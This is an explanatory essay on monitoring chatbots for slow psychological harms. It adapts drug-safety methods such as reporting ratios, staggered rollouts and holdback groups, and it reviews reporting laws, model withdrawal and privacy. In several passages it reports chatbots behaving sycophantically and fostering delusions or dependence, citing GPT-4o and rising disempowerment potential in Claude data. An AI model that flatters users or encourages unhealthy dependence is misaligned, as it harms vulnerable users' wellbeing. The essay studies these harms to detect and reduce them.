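Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, and they know that these reports miss many side effects. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir covered 37 studies that compared reported side effects with those found by other methods. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. If chatbot users reported harm at the same rate, and a company opened an investigation after three reports, about 50 people would already have been harmed. The reporting rate for chatbots could easily be lower, because few people think of chatbots as having side effects.

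Regulators usually don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of its reports. The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)],

where a is the number of reports about this drug that mention the side effect and b the number that don't, while c and d are the same counts for other drugs. A chatbot company could compare versions in the same way. If 40 of 1,000 complaints about a new version mention delusions, against 60 of 6,000 about older ones, the ratio is 4% divided by 1%, or 4. A common rule treats a ratio of at least 2, with three or more cases and a statistical test, as a reason to investigate.

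The ratio is easy to distort. A newspaper story about chatbot delusions will prompt more reports of them, and complaints about a price rise can obscure them. Publicity may also have affected the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied. Most of the 86 reports with a known date described harm that began between April and September 2025. The withdrawn GPT-4o update fell in that period, but chatbot use and press coverage were also growing. Morrin and colleagues began collecting reports only in August, when recent cases were freshest in people's minds. They call their findings preliminary signal detection and draw no conclusion about cause.

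Because voluntary reports miss many harms, the FDA also looks for them in health records. Its Sentinel system sends queries to insurers and health organisations, which run them on their own data and return the results without handing over patients' records. AI companies have an advantage over drug makers here because they know who used which version, when and for how long.

### Getting from a signal to a cause

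A company that kept a holdback group should first check whether distress also rose in that group, which would suggest a cause other than the new version.

Without a holdback group, a company can estimate an update's effect by comparing people who received it at different times. Suppose users in one region get a new version in March and those in another get it in April. During March, the rate of flagged users rises from 70 to 91 per 100,000 in the first region and from 70 to 77 in the second. The new version's estimated effect is 21 − 7, or 14 per 100,000. This method works only if the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the update, so the company should check that they rose and fell together in earlier months. For a slow harm, the gap between the two dates also has to be long enough for cases to appear.

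The company must use the same detector and threshold throughout. OpenAI warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, and a better detector finds more cases, which can look like a rise in illness. Rerunning the new detector on old conversations would solve this, but privacy rules may have required the company to delete them. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so when Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend, they used more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated, which Anthropic keeps longer.

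In those data, disempowerment potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The increase remained when the researchers looked only at high-risk topics, so a change of topics can't explain all of it. But more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues also take the gradual rise as a sign that the new models were not the whole cause. That argument works better for flattery, which should jump as soon as people switch models, than for attachment, which would build up gradually even if the new model were entirely responsible.

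Distress can increase use, so a comparison of heavy and light users should start with people who show no signs of a problem and check whether heavy use in one month predicts signs in the next. Better still, the company can randomly choose which users get reminders to take a break. If the reminders reduce use and the users who get them become less dependent than those who don't, that is good evidence that heavy use contributes to dependence.

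Drug investigators also ask whether a symptom fades when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they start again. If a chatbot user's delusions lift during a two-week break and return when they resume use, that is similar evidence, although the person may also have slept better or started treatment during the break. Nobody should resume using a chatbot suspected of causing psychosis just to test the link. Outages let a company study brief interruptions without deliberately cutting anyone off, but a few hours offline can reveal only immediate distress.

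### What the law requires companies to report

The main laws on advanced AI set reporting thresholds that most slow harms don't meet. The table describes the laws as enacted, but legislatures amend them often, so anyone relying on a threshold or date should check the current text.

| Law | Start date | What a company must report or do | Does slow psychological harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Report serious incidents, including death or serious harm to health | Severe individual cases can |
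| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Almost never |
| California SB 243 | January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | Maintain a suicide protocol; report the number of referrals to crisis services | Only suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; remind users they are talking to a machine | Only suicidal thoughts and self-harm; no incident reports |
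| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Almost never |

The European rules come closest to covering slow harms. For models with "systemic risk", the Act requires companies to report serious incidents that the model directly or indirectly led to. The voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. A user's hospitalisation for psychosis could therefore qualify, but a million people becoming slightly lonelier probably would not, because no single person would have suffered serious harm.

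The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, or suspects that this is reasonably likely. A company that never investigates is less likely to trigger them. American drug makers have less room to avoid reporting, because they must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days whether or not they believe the drug was responsible.

SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or a model escaping control. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 separate suicides over two years, they probably wouldn't count as one incident. The RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced models, has a similar focus.

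SB 243 covers companion chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, which arguably includes ChatGPT. But the count of crisis referrals it requires is a poor measure of harm, because it will rise if more users are suicidal, if the software gets better at detecting them, or if the company gains users. The law does not require companies to count people who become delusional or dependent.

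Williams and Scurrell argue that public incident counts are far too low because legal thresholds are high. For slow harms, a better rule would require companies to report rates at fixed intervals as well as individual disasters. McBain and colleagues published a proposal of this kind in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026, according to a summary by epocrates. It would divide conversations into crises, requests for clinical help and broader emotional use, with standard reporting for all three. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't currently be compared because OpenAI counts weekly users who show attachment and Anthropic counts conversations.

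### Acting on a finding

A company that finds a likely harm can change the system prompt, retrain the model, or send risky conversations to a safer one, as OpenAI began doing in 2025, rather than withdraw the model. In February 2026, OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. After each change, the company should repeat the measurement that revealed the problem, preferably with some users randomly assigned to receive the change later.

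Withdrawing a model is harder when people have grown attached to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model for paying subscribers after they objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some told OpenAI they needed more time, or preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Partly because of that preference, OpenAI kept offering a model that was much more sycophantic than its replacement.

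On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that many protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI removed GPT-4o anyway, but kept it available to software developers, so determined users could still reach it through other products.

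OpenAI said that most people had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and that it had given newer models more personality and more settings for warmth. Those changes may have made leaving GPT-4o easier, but they could also transfer users' attachment to another model. OpenAI did not present the retirement as a response to harm. A company withdrawing a model for safety reasons might have to act faster, with less time to prepare a replacement people like.

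Commercial pressure also makes slow harms harder to fix. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A safety team that wants to make a model less warm may therefore be working against another team's target.

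It helps to plan how to withdraw a model before it becomes necessary. If the danger is not immediate, the company can give notice, let people export their conversations, and move a randomly chosen group of users off the model first to see how they cope. It can also offer human support to users who seem dependent. Following these users for a few months afterwards would show whether their distress passes and whether they see more of their friends or just move to another chatbot. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o in May 2025, far fewer people would have had time to become attached to it.

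### Privacy and control of the data

The best monitoring for slow harms is also the most intrusive, because it links one person's intimate conversations over months. People who know a company is searching their chats may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some, like Rottenberg, who confide in nobody else. A wrong alert to a parent or trusted contact could also expose a secret. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping research separate from alerts, deleting identifying details early, and asking permission before linking conversations to surveys. But leaving out everyone who refuses would bias the results, so they should at least report how many people refused.

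Outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, run their own studies on roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups could publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic still chose the partners and paid to run the studies. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after, according to an appendix from Anthropic. Outsiders could study slow harms in the same way if they had data from a longer period and a way to follow individual users.

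Privacy protections made mistakes harder to detect. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The researchers tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some that worked there failed on conversations with Claude. For research on delusions or dependence, it would be much better to have clinicians check the chats of a small group of users who agree to this.

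Even good monitoring can't find a slow harm until some people have suffered it. Companies still need to monitor, since the harm would otherwise continue unnoticed, but this delay strengthens the case for releasing a model to fewer people first. For the same reason, a company should turn each confirmed case into a test for its next model.
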